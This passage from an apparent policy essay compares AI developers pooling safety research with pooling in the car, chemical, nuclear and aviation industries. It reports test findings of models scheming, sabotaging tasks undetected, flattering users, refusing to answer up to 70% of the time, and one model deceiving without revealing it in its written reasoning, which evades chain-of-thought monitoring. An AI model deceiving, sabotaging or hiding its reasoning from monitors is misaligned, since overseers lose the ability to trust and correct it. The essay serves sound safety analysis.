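Nearly all of this evidence concerns knowledge and prediction, so it is weak evidence about whether models deceive people in the same situations. Models differ more on questions of values. Anthropic describes a study that used over 300,000 scenarios to force models to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of the scenarios. Anthropic and OpenAI also use different methods to train their models to follow their principles.

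### Similarity that arises without a pool

Much of the similarity would exist even if developers had never agreed to share anything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes it to companies training on overlapping public data, building on the same base models and evaluating their models with the same tests. It also cites a study in which combining different models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent.

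Knowledge also spreads between rivals through public science, patents and researchers who change jobs, as Dasgupta and Maskin mention. Rivals can even benefit from just learning that a problem has a solution. Dasgupta and Maskin cite historians who estimated that, by the end of 1947, perhaps 25 organisations could have made a transistor just from knowing that one was possible. An announcement that a deception detector works might similarly help rivals build one, even if its inventor kept the method secret.

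Developers already rely on some of the same safety methods. Several companies, for example, read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs that it plans to deceive. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories jointly described this method as effective but fragile. If future models stopped writing their real reasons, every developer relying on the method would lose it at about the same time.

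None of these studies compares members of a pool with developers outside it, so they can't show how much similarity pooling adds. Kim and colleagues published their results in June 2025, three months after the Frontier Model Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement, so the agreement can hardly explain those results.

The type of research developers share also affects how similar they become. A warning about a jailbreak helps them remove a weakness they had in common, and each can fix it in its own way. Sharing a detector or training method is riskier because any flaw in it spreads to every developer that uses it.

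### The 2025 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

Supporters of pooling reply that rivals can find each other's mistakes. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried this by running their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each company switched off some of the safeguards that surround its models so the tests would measure the models themselves. The companies showed each other their results to avoid misunderstandings, then published them on 27 August.

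*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic mostly used an AI agent to hold thousands of simulated conversations with each company's models, and another model to score the conversations. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In scheming tests it designed with the research organisation Apollo Research, OpenAI put models in 13 situations that tempted them to break a rule or lie about their work.

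| Tester | Behaviour tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than Claude, while o3 was about as cautious as Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic | Flattering users or agreeing too readily | Every model except o3 had some trouble, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to encourage apparent delusions |
| Anthropic | Sabotaging a task without detection | Claude succeeded more often, mostly because it worked better with the testing software |
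| OpenAI | Following the operator's instructions when a user objects | Claude did slightly better than o3 and much better than the others |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini scored higher, but grading errors explained most of the gap on one test |
| OpenAI | Inventing facts | Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and invented more |
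| OpenAI | Scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, with almost no difference between the companies overall |

Anthropic found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned", but it saw worrying behaviour from all of them in simulated settings.

The results show both shared and separate weaknesses. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming tests to catch its own smaller models, yet Anthropic's models did no better on them overall. In another test, users tried to persuade a model to abandon its instructions. Some attempts worked on at least five of the seven versions tested, but the two best models tended to fail on different attempts.

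When o3 planned to lie, it usually said so openly in its written reasoning, while Opus 4 often avoided words connected with lying even when it went on to deceive. A detector that worked well on o3 might therefore miss deception in Opus 4, and a company that tested the detector only on its own models wouldn't know.

### Whether rivals found what the owner had missed

Both companies said they had learned from the exercise. Anthropic said OpenAI's results had revealed limitations in its own models and that testing OpenAI's models had improved its tools. OpenAI valued some of the less conventional scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, but said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on.

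Anthropic and OpenAI both warned against treating the results as exact comparisons. Anthropic had built some of its software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using it in about 6% of all conversations. Anthropic also couldn't include o3-pro, which didn't work with its software, or run tests that required access to a model's private reasoning. OpenAI had designed many of its tests around the weaknesses of its own models, which may have made Claude look better.

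Anthropic also used Claude to score conversations from both Claude and OpenAI's models. The scoring model usually wasn't told which model it was judging, but it could still miss mistakes that it shared with that model. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given.

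A rival's check is more useful the more it differs from the owner's. In the earlier example, each test had a 20% chance of missing a deceptive model, and two independent tests both missed it 4% of the time. If the correlation between the tests is 0.5, the chance that both miss it rises to 12% under Dasgupta and Maskin's formula. The second test still helps, but only half as much as it would if the tests were independent.

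OpenAI wanted more standardisation to make future exercises easier. Shared testing software would do that without making the checks alike, as long as each company kept writing its own scenarios. If a pool also standardised the scenarios, a company testing a rival's model would mostly repeat checks the rival had already made.

Commercial rivalry could also hinder cooperation on safety testing. In the month the companies published their results, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

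Anthropic expected such exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. It thought publishing its test materials would help more developers. Published tests would give a small company checks it couldn't afford to build, but developers who used them instead of writing their own would all tend to miss the same things.

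## What happened when other industries pooled safety and pollution research

Carmakers, toolmakers, chemical companies, nuclear power companies and airlines have all pooled work on safety or pollution. Some of them also agreed to hold back improvements, or were accused of doing so. In other industries, serious accidents became much rarer after companies began sharing what they knew. None of these industries closely resembles AI, but their records give some idea of which terms in a pooling agreement do harm and what prevents abuse.

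### American carmakers and smog

In 1953, as smog in Los Angeles was becoming a political problem, the American carmakers agreed to research pollution together. In 1955 they added a cross-licence that let each use the others' patents on pollution controls without paying royalties, so a company that invented a better device would gain no lead over the others.

Los Angeles County officials, who had been pressing the companies for better controls for years, asked the Justice Department to investigate in 1965. The department decided against criminal charges, but in January 1969 it filed a civil suit against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls and to fit them only on dates that suited all of them. According to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the suit claimed that the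 carmakers finally acted only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices. It also accused them of using the cross-licence to limit what they would pay outsiders for patents, which would have given others less reason to work on the problem.

The carmakers denied the charges, and Chrysler warned that such charges would discourage joint work on pollution. According to Pop History Dig, the government thought the companies had used their meetings to conspire to hold back technology, while the companies said they were cooperating to advance it.

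No court decided who was right, because in October 1969 the companies accepted a consent decree, a settlement enforced by a court, without admitting guilt or paying a fine. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards. The first ban covered useful exchanges as well as harmful ones, so the decree stopped much of the pooling altogether.

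The Justice Department later agreed with the carmakers not to renew the decree, and a judge approved. In November 1981 he withdrew his approval because the parties had not followed the procedure the law requires for such settlements. The *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982) replaced the original decree a year later, again by consent and without findings of fact.

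Lawsuits over the smog did no better. Twenty-two states, along with cities and individuals, sued over what they described as a 16-year conspiracy. In a 1973 ruling in these suits, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the judge noted that the plaintiffs had conceded they would not try to prove any specific delay, and he objected to using antitrust law for purposes unrelated to it. An appeals court dismissed the cases in June 1976, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

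Few advances in pollution control reached new cars between 1953 and 1969. An agreement among the companies to go slowly could explain this, but so could a hard problem that customers didn't want to pay to solve. Progress came much faster after the Clean Air Act of 1970 ordered cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants, and most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters. The decree was in force throughout and might have helped, but the law is the more obvious cause.

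Gilbert cited this case in 1995 as an alleged example of companies slowing their joint research. For AI, the alleged united front may be a more relevant danger than the slowed research. If all the leading developers tell a government that no reliable deception detector will be ready for three years, officials have little way to check the claim. Outside suppliers with working devices provided a check on the carmakers' claims. A university group might do the same for AI if it had access to the newest closed models.

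### German carmakers and the AdBlue tank

The European case did produce a finding. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust can remove them. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss this technology, and much of what they did was legal. But from June 2009 to October 2014 they also agreed on the size of the AdBlue tank and how far a car should travel between refills. They also exchanged sensitive information about how much fluid their cars would use.

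Tank size mattered because none of the companies wanted drivers to refill more than once a year. If a tank has to last a year, a smaller one means less fluid per kilometre and more pollution. The European Commission found in July 2021 that the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required and had colluded to avoid competing on it. The Commission treated the agreement as a restriction of competition by its nature, so it didn't need to show any effect on the cars.

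Daimler revealed the cartel to the Commission and so avoided a fine of about €727 million. BMW and Volkswagen paid €875 million between them. The Commission had reduced the fines for all parties by 20% because it had never before prohibited a cartel solely for restricting technical development. It dropped a second charge, about filters for petrol cars, for lack of evidence.

All three companies admitted taking part, but the two that paid fines disputed what the case meant. BMW Group maintained in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* (2021) that the talks had not influenced its products. According to Daily Sabah, Volkswagen complained that the Commission was treating technical cooperation as an antitrust violation for the first time, and said that no customers had been harmed.

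Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, tried to measure the harm. They collected data on cars sold in Europe from 2007 to 2018, including tank sizes and on-road emissions. The average tank held about 16 litres, and they calculated that cars needed about 13 litres more to meet the legal limit in real driving. On average, diesel cars emitted three times the limit.

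A larger tank cost carmakers about €42 a litre, and buyers would have paid about €231 to avoid losing the luggage space. Together these came to nearly €800 a car, while the benefit went mostly to people breathing the air outside. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that the agreement made both carmakers and car buyers better off, but that the extra pollution left society as a whole €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion worse off. So Volkswagen was roughly right about the average customer, though buyers who wanted a cleaner car lost the chance to choose one. The fines paid were little more than half the lowest estimate of the damage.

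The range is wide because it's uncertain what the companies would have done separately. In one of the study's scenarios, the whole industry would have met the limit if the three companies hadn't colluded. In another, carmakers would have broken it anyway, and the agreement only made the three companies' tanks even smaller. There is some evidence for this second kind of effect, because the three used about 8% less fluid relative to fuel than other carmakers did. But their tanks varied considerably, so they never settled on a single size.

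The Commission described an agreement not to do better than the law required, but the economists found cars that did much worse than the law required. The Commission did not rule on whether the cars met the emission standards. They officially met the standards because the tests took place in a laboratory, where some cars polluted far less than on the road. An AI developer could likewise pass a fixed set of safety tests with a model that behaves worse in use.

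#### Why the companies broke the rule together

Alé-Chilet and colleagues explain why companies might prefer to break a rule as a group. Suppose a carmaker that fits small tanks on its own would gain €100 million from buyers who like the extra luggage space, but expects to lose €150 million through fines and damage to its reputation. It has no reason to fit them. If three carmakers shrink their tanks together, each gains less, say €60 million, because none has an advantage over the others. But if the expected penalty falls to €40 million each, each carmaker gains €20 million overall. An additional expected antitrust fine of more than €20 million each would deter them.

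Breaking a rule together can lower the expected penalty for several reasons. Small tanks look less suspicious if several companies have them. A competitor that is breaking the rule itself is unlikely to report the others, and a government may hesitate to punish a whole national industry. Companies caught together also share the blame, which the study estimates would have reduced the damage to each one's reputation by 22% to 43%. The study estimates the total reduction in expected penalties at €69 million or more in some scenarios and €345 million or more in others.

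A shared reputation can give developers a reason to help each other avoid accidents, but here it had the opposite effect. If every leading developer skips the same safety test and something goes wrong, each can say it followed normal industry practice.

Two other details of the case are relevant to AI. The working group was made up of engineers who worked separately from the pricing departments, and the study found no evidence of price collusion, so keeping salespeople out of safety meetings would not have prevented this agreement. The group's legitimate research may also have helped sustain the agreement, because members could have excluded a company from future projects for fitting larger tanks, though the study doesn't measure whether that threat mattered.

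The agreement broke down after the EU introduced road tests, which measured emissions better. The three companies increased the fluid their cars used from about 1.6% to about 1.8% of fuel, and their emissions fell substantially.

#### The cooperation that the Commission allowed

Because no one had been fined for this kind of agreement before, the Commission's competition department also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation it saw no reason to act against. Its letter, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), lists eight such parts. The letter isn't a formal decision, but it is one of the few documents in which an authority separates the acceptable parts of a single research partnership from the unacceptable ones.

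| What the carmakers did together | Why the department left it alone |
|---|---|
| Developed a software platform to control the dose of AdBlue | Each company configured it separately for its own cars |
| Concentrated joint work on liquid systems | Each could still develop and sell other technologies |
| Standardised the filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, with no apparent loss of cleaning |
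| Wrote common specifications for parts | These set minimums that any company could exceed |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Suppliers could make one product for every car |
| Discussed how to warn drivers to refill | Buyers didn't seem to choose cars by their warnings |
| Discussed where drivers would refill | Companies shared expected demand only as anonymous totals |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | It could influence legislation but not the companies' own conduct in the market |

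A shared deception detector would resemble the joint software. By the department's reasoning, three developers could build one together as long as each decided how to use it on its own models. They could focus their joint work on a single method if each remained free to develop and market others. An agreement on how many of an agent's actions to check would be closer to the agreement on tank size.

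As the last row shows, European carmakers could agree on what to tell legislators, whereas the American decree of 1969 barred companies from presenting a united front to regulators. For AI, the stricter American rule has some merit in discussions of what is technically possible, where a false consensus could do the most damage.

### The agreement not to advertise recycling

In April 2025, European authorities punished carmakers for an agreement about advertising. EU law requires at least 85% of a car to be recyclable. *Car industry settles competition law case*, from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, reports that the main manufacturers in Europe agreed not to advertise if their cars exceeded that minimum. The agreement lasted from 2002 to 2017. Its members recorded it in a document called the ELV Charta, after "end-of-life vehicles", which was meant to "avoid a competitive race".

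Nearly all the manufacturers also agreed not to tell customers how much recycled material their new cars contained. This may have mattered more, because the law set no minimum for recycled content (CMA, *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features*, 2025). Customer demand was therefore one of the few sources of pressure to use recycled material.

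When a manufacturer broke the agreement, others complained and the European trade association, which chaired the meetings, intervened. Mercedes-Benz eventually reported the arrangement and avoided a €35 million fine in the EU, according to DW. The European Commission fined the others a total of about €458 million, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*, and the CMA added almost £78 million. Both sets of fines also covered a separate agreement not to pay the businesses that dismantle old cars, so they don't show how seriously the authorities took the advertising alone.

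According to Recycling Magazine, the European Commission found that the companies wanted to stop buyers from considering recycling when choosing a car, which could reduce the pressure to exceed legal requirements. The CMA thought the agreement might also have weakened the incentive to invest, but it made no finding on actual effects, and nobody has shown that the cars became less recyclable.

This agreement left each manufacturer free to exceed 85% but removed the reward for doing so. A common AI safety test with only a pass mark could have the same effect, and developers that agreed to withhold their scores might say they were doing so to prevent misleading claims.

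### SawStop and the other makers of table saws

Table saw injuries send about 30,000 Americans to emergency rooms each year. Around 2000 the inventor Stephen Gass built a saw that detects contact with skin and stops the blade within a few milliseconds, leaving a nick instead of an amputation. His company, SawStop, offered to license the device to the established manufacturers. Ryobi came close to signing, but none of the talks led to a saw on the market, so SawStop began making its own saws.

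In 2014 SawStop sued, alleging that the manufacturers had agreed at a trade association meeting in 2001 not to license its safety technology. They allegedly feared lawsuits. As long as nobody sold a saw with the technology, an injured carpenter would struggle to argue that an ordinary saw was defective, but once one major company adopted it, the others would look negligent. That fear was reasonable, since in 2010 a jury awarded $1.5 million to a man injured by a Ryobi saw without such technology.

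The manufacturers gave other reasons for refusing, including the cost of the device, the size of the royalty and the risk that the blade would stop unnecessarily. Each could have decided independently to refuse. In *SD3 v. Black & Decker* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that SawStop had alleged enough for its boycott claim to proceed against most of the companies. The judges had to assume at this stage that SawStop's account was true, so they made no finding that a boycott had happened. The court rejected SawStop's claim that the companies had unlawfully manipulated safety standards, partly because the standards didn't keep SawStop's saws off the market. The case ended in 2018, when the same court agreed that SawStop had sued too late.

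Several manufacturers also started a joint venture in 2003 to research ways to prevent blade injuries, including skin detection. It led to better blade guards, which reached the market from about 2007. Guards help only if people leave them on. Staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator, later found no discernible fall in injuries up to 2015. Bosch introduced a saw with its own detection system that year, but a trade ruling that the saw infringed SawStop's patents kept it out of the American market.

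It isn't clear how much the venture reduced safety, if at all. The companies may have had less reason to compete to find an alternative to SawStop, or the patents may have left them few alternatives to find. The company with the safest product may also want to charge heavily for it, as SawStop did. A pool of AI developers that shared its detector freely would avoid that problem.

The alleged motive applies closely to AI. If one developer proved that a cheap detector catches most deceptive behaviour, anyone harmed by another developer's agent could ask in court why that developer hadn't used it. Fear of such lawsuits could give members of a joint project another reason to work slowly.

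### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared stricter laws and a lasting loss of public trust. In 1988 their trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care that required members to follow common codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and the transport of chemicals. Members also exchanged advice on following the codes. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties for members that ignored the codes.

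King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, compared chemical companies that belonged to the association with those that didn't, using the emissions that American plants had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. Members tended to pollute more than other companies in the same lines of business, and after the programme began they improved more slowly. King and Lenox suggest that without penalties, poor performers can join for the reputation and change little.

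This comparison could mislead if companies joined because they already had problems that were hard to fix. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for that with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used differences in regulatory pressure on companies, which affected whether a company joined but should not have directly affected how much a particular plant polluted. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline.

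The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction.

The results may differ because a serious accident at one plant could hurt the other members as well as the owner, while its routine emissions did the other members almost no harm. An accident could destroy the owner's equipment and, as Bhopal had shown, bring new laws on the whole industry. The codes may instead have contained better advice about accidents than about emissions, and neither study separates the effect of shared advice from that of the common rules.

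AI developers might follow the same pattern, doing more to help each other prevent disasters than to reduce frequent small harms, such as scams written with a chatbot. The public seldom traces these harms to a particular company.

The programme's trade association began requiring independent certification in the 2000s, after the period these studies cover, so their results don't show how a pool with outside auditors would perform.

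### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 threatened the whole American nuclear industry. By the end of the year, the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every company with a nuclear plant joined. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching people work and comparing what they do with best practice elsewhere. The institute also collects reports of equipment failures and near misses and passes on the lessons.

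The institute grades each plant but does not publish the grades. The chief executives hear them at a private meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, since the industry-owned insurer takes the grades into account.

The companies had an unusually strong interest in each other's safety. By law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, up to a limit that now exceeds $150 million per reactor. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

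Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a plant, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. The institute's effect is hard to isolate because every company joined, which left no outsiders to compare with, and because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

The institute's failure at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests how much the regulator mattered. The institute criticised the plant for years without much result, and it had no power to stop the reactor. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had slept on duty. After the shutdown, the institute's complaints finally carried enough weight to help force out the company's top executives.

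This example is limited as evidence about rivalry, mainly because most of the companies barely competed. Each sold electricity in its own area, so a better-run plant didn't take customers from another. When some states introduced competition in the late 1990s, many plants changed owners. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) found no evidence that their safety got worse, and some measures improved. Competition and peer review can therefore coexist, although plant owners already had a good reason to avoid trouble, because a plant that has to shut down sells no electricity. An AI developer, by contrast, can usually keep selling a model while it investigates a fault.

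The institute's methods should carry over to AI better than its results. Anthropic and OpenAI have already tested each other's models, and embedded evaluators would resemble the institute's visiting teams. But no AI developer has to pay when a rival's model causes damage. Members of an AI institute would therefore have less reason to be strict with each other, and an insurer or regulator would have to apply more of the pressure.

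### Airlines that share their near misses

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington struck a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

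In 1976, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, controllers and others describe mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The FAA normally waives the penalty if a pilot broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days. People are more willing to report to NASA than to the FAA because NASA has no power to punish them.

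Airlines later began to pool more of their data. In the late 1990s manufacturers, airlines, unions and the government formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studied past crashes, chose the most promising precautions and tracked their use. In 2007 the regulator set up a programme that combines recorded flight data and crew reports from many airlines. Its rules prevent airlines from using the data to judge a particular competitor.

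The safety team aimed to cut the risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States by 80% in ten years, and by its own count the risk fell by 83%. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since newer aircraft were safer and accident rates were falling in other countries too. Regulation also contributed. For example, the aviation regulator made systems that warn pilots of high ground compulsory, and these systems prevented many crashes.

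The collision near Reagan National Airport in January 2025, which killed 67 people, showed that collecting reports is not enough if nobody acts on them in time. Investigators searched data collected before the crash and found more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport, including 85 at very short range.

Airlines compete hard on fares and routes, so aviation is better evidence than nuclear power that rivals can pool safety information. But airlines competed little on safety to begin with, so pooling could not have reduced that competition much. Most passengers can't compare the safety of two large airlines, and *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found that a fatal crash reduced an airline's market value by only about 1% on average. AI is similar where customers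 can't judge safety for themselves, but public tests are starting to help them do so.

The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of warnings is the nearest AI equivalent to NASA's aviation reporting system, but only companies take part. An engineer who sees a near miss at an AI lab has no similar outside body to report it to, and no promise that an honest mistake won't be punished.

### Comparing the cases

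The table compares the cases on four points that could explain why some turned out better than others.

| Case | Did the companies agree on a level? | Did a regulator set a minimum? | Could outsiders see the results? | Did one company's failure hurt the others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American smog | Allegedly, through common dates for fitting devices | Very little until the 1960s | Not what was technically possible | Hardly |
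| AdBlue tanks | Yes | Yes, with weak tests | Not until road tests | Partly, but they also shared the blame |
| Car recycling | No, they agreed not to advertise it | Yes for recyclability, no for recycled content | No, by agreement | No |
| Table saws | Allegedly, by refusing a safer device | Not for skin detection | Buyers could see which saws had it | No, but one company's improvement could |
| Responsible Care | Common codes without penalties | Yes | Emissions, but not whether members followed the codes | For disasters, but not for routine pollution |
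| Nuclear power | Common standards above the legal minimum | Yes, with power to shut plants | The regulator and insurer more than the public | Very much |
| Aviation | Common precautions, which regulators sometimes made compulsory | Yes | Crashes, but not each airline's near misses | To some extent |

The nuclear companies also agreed on a common standard, but their plants improved. Unlike the companies in the AdBlue case, they aimed to raise the worst plants towards the best, and none had promised to stop at the standard. A developer's lawyers could judge beforehand whether an agreement is likely to limit safety by looking for terms that penalise a member for doing more than the rest.

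A legal minimum wasn't enough alone either. The German carmakers had one and fell short of it, because nobody measured what their cars emitted on the road. In the two encouraging cases, regulators could inspect the companies and stop them from operating. AI developers currently face much less oversight of this kind. For instance, the United States accord on internal controls is voluntary, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI may have no power to stop a release.

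Public information did not consistently help. Anyone could look up a chemical plant's emissions, yet Responsible Care's members still polluted more. Nuclear grades are secret, and aviation depends on keeping reports anonymous. Secrecy seems to have worked where someone with power over the companies could see the information they withheld from the public. That would support confidential incident reports in AI if a regulator or insurer also received them, but it wouldn't justify hiding the scores that let customers compare finished products.

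Common losses have the clearest effect, though the evidence comes from few cases. Nuclear companies would all have suffered losses from another meltdown, and chemical companies reduced accidents but not routine pollution. In the smog and recycling cases, the companies lost almost nothing when a rival did badly. A government could create common losses for AI developers by making each contribute when a rival's model causes a catastrophe. But it would have to keep them from spreading the blame so widely, as the German carmakers did, that none had much to fear.

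These cases are not a fair sample of pooling. The carmakers' agreements are on record because a participant confessed or a government investigated, whereas a research partnership that works produces no court case. If one partnership in twenty were harmful and authorities found half of those, every case in the legal records would involve a harmful partnership, even though 95% of partnerships were sound. Harmful agreements also go undetected, particularly if they only delay a product that customers never knew was possible.

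The nuclear power and aviation cases are biased the other way, because people tend to write about them as models of success. Responsible Care comes closest to a fair test, since researchers measured members and non-members without choosing the programme for its result. But it is only one programme, and its record was good on accidents but bad on pollution.
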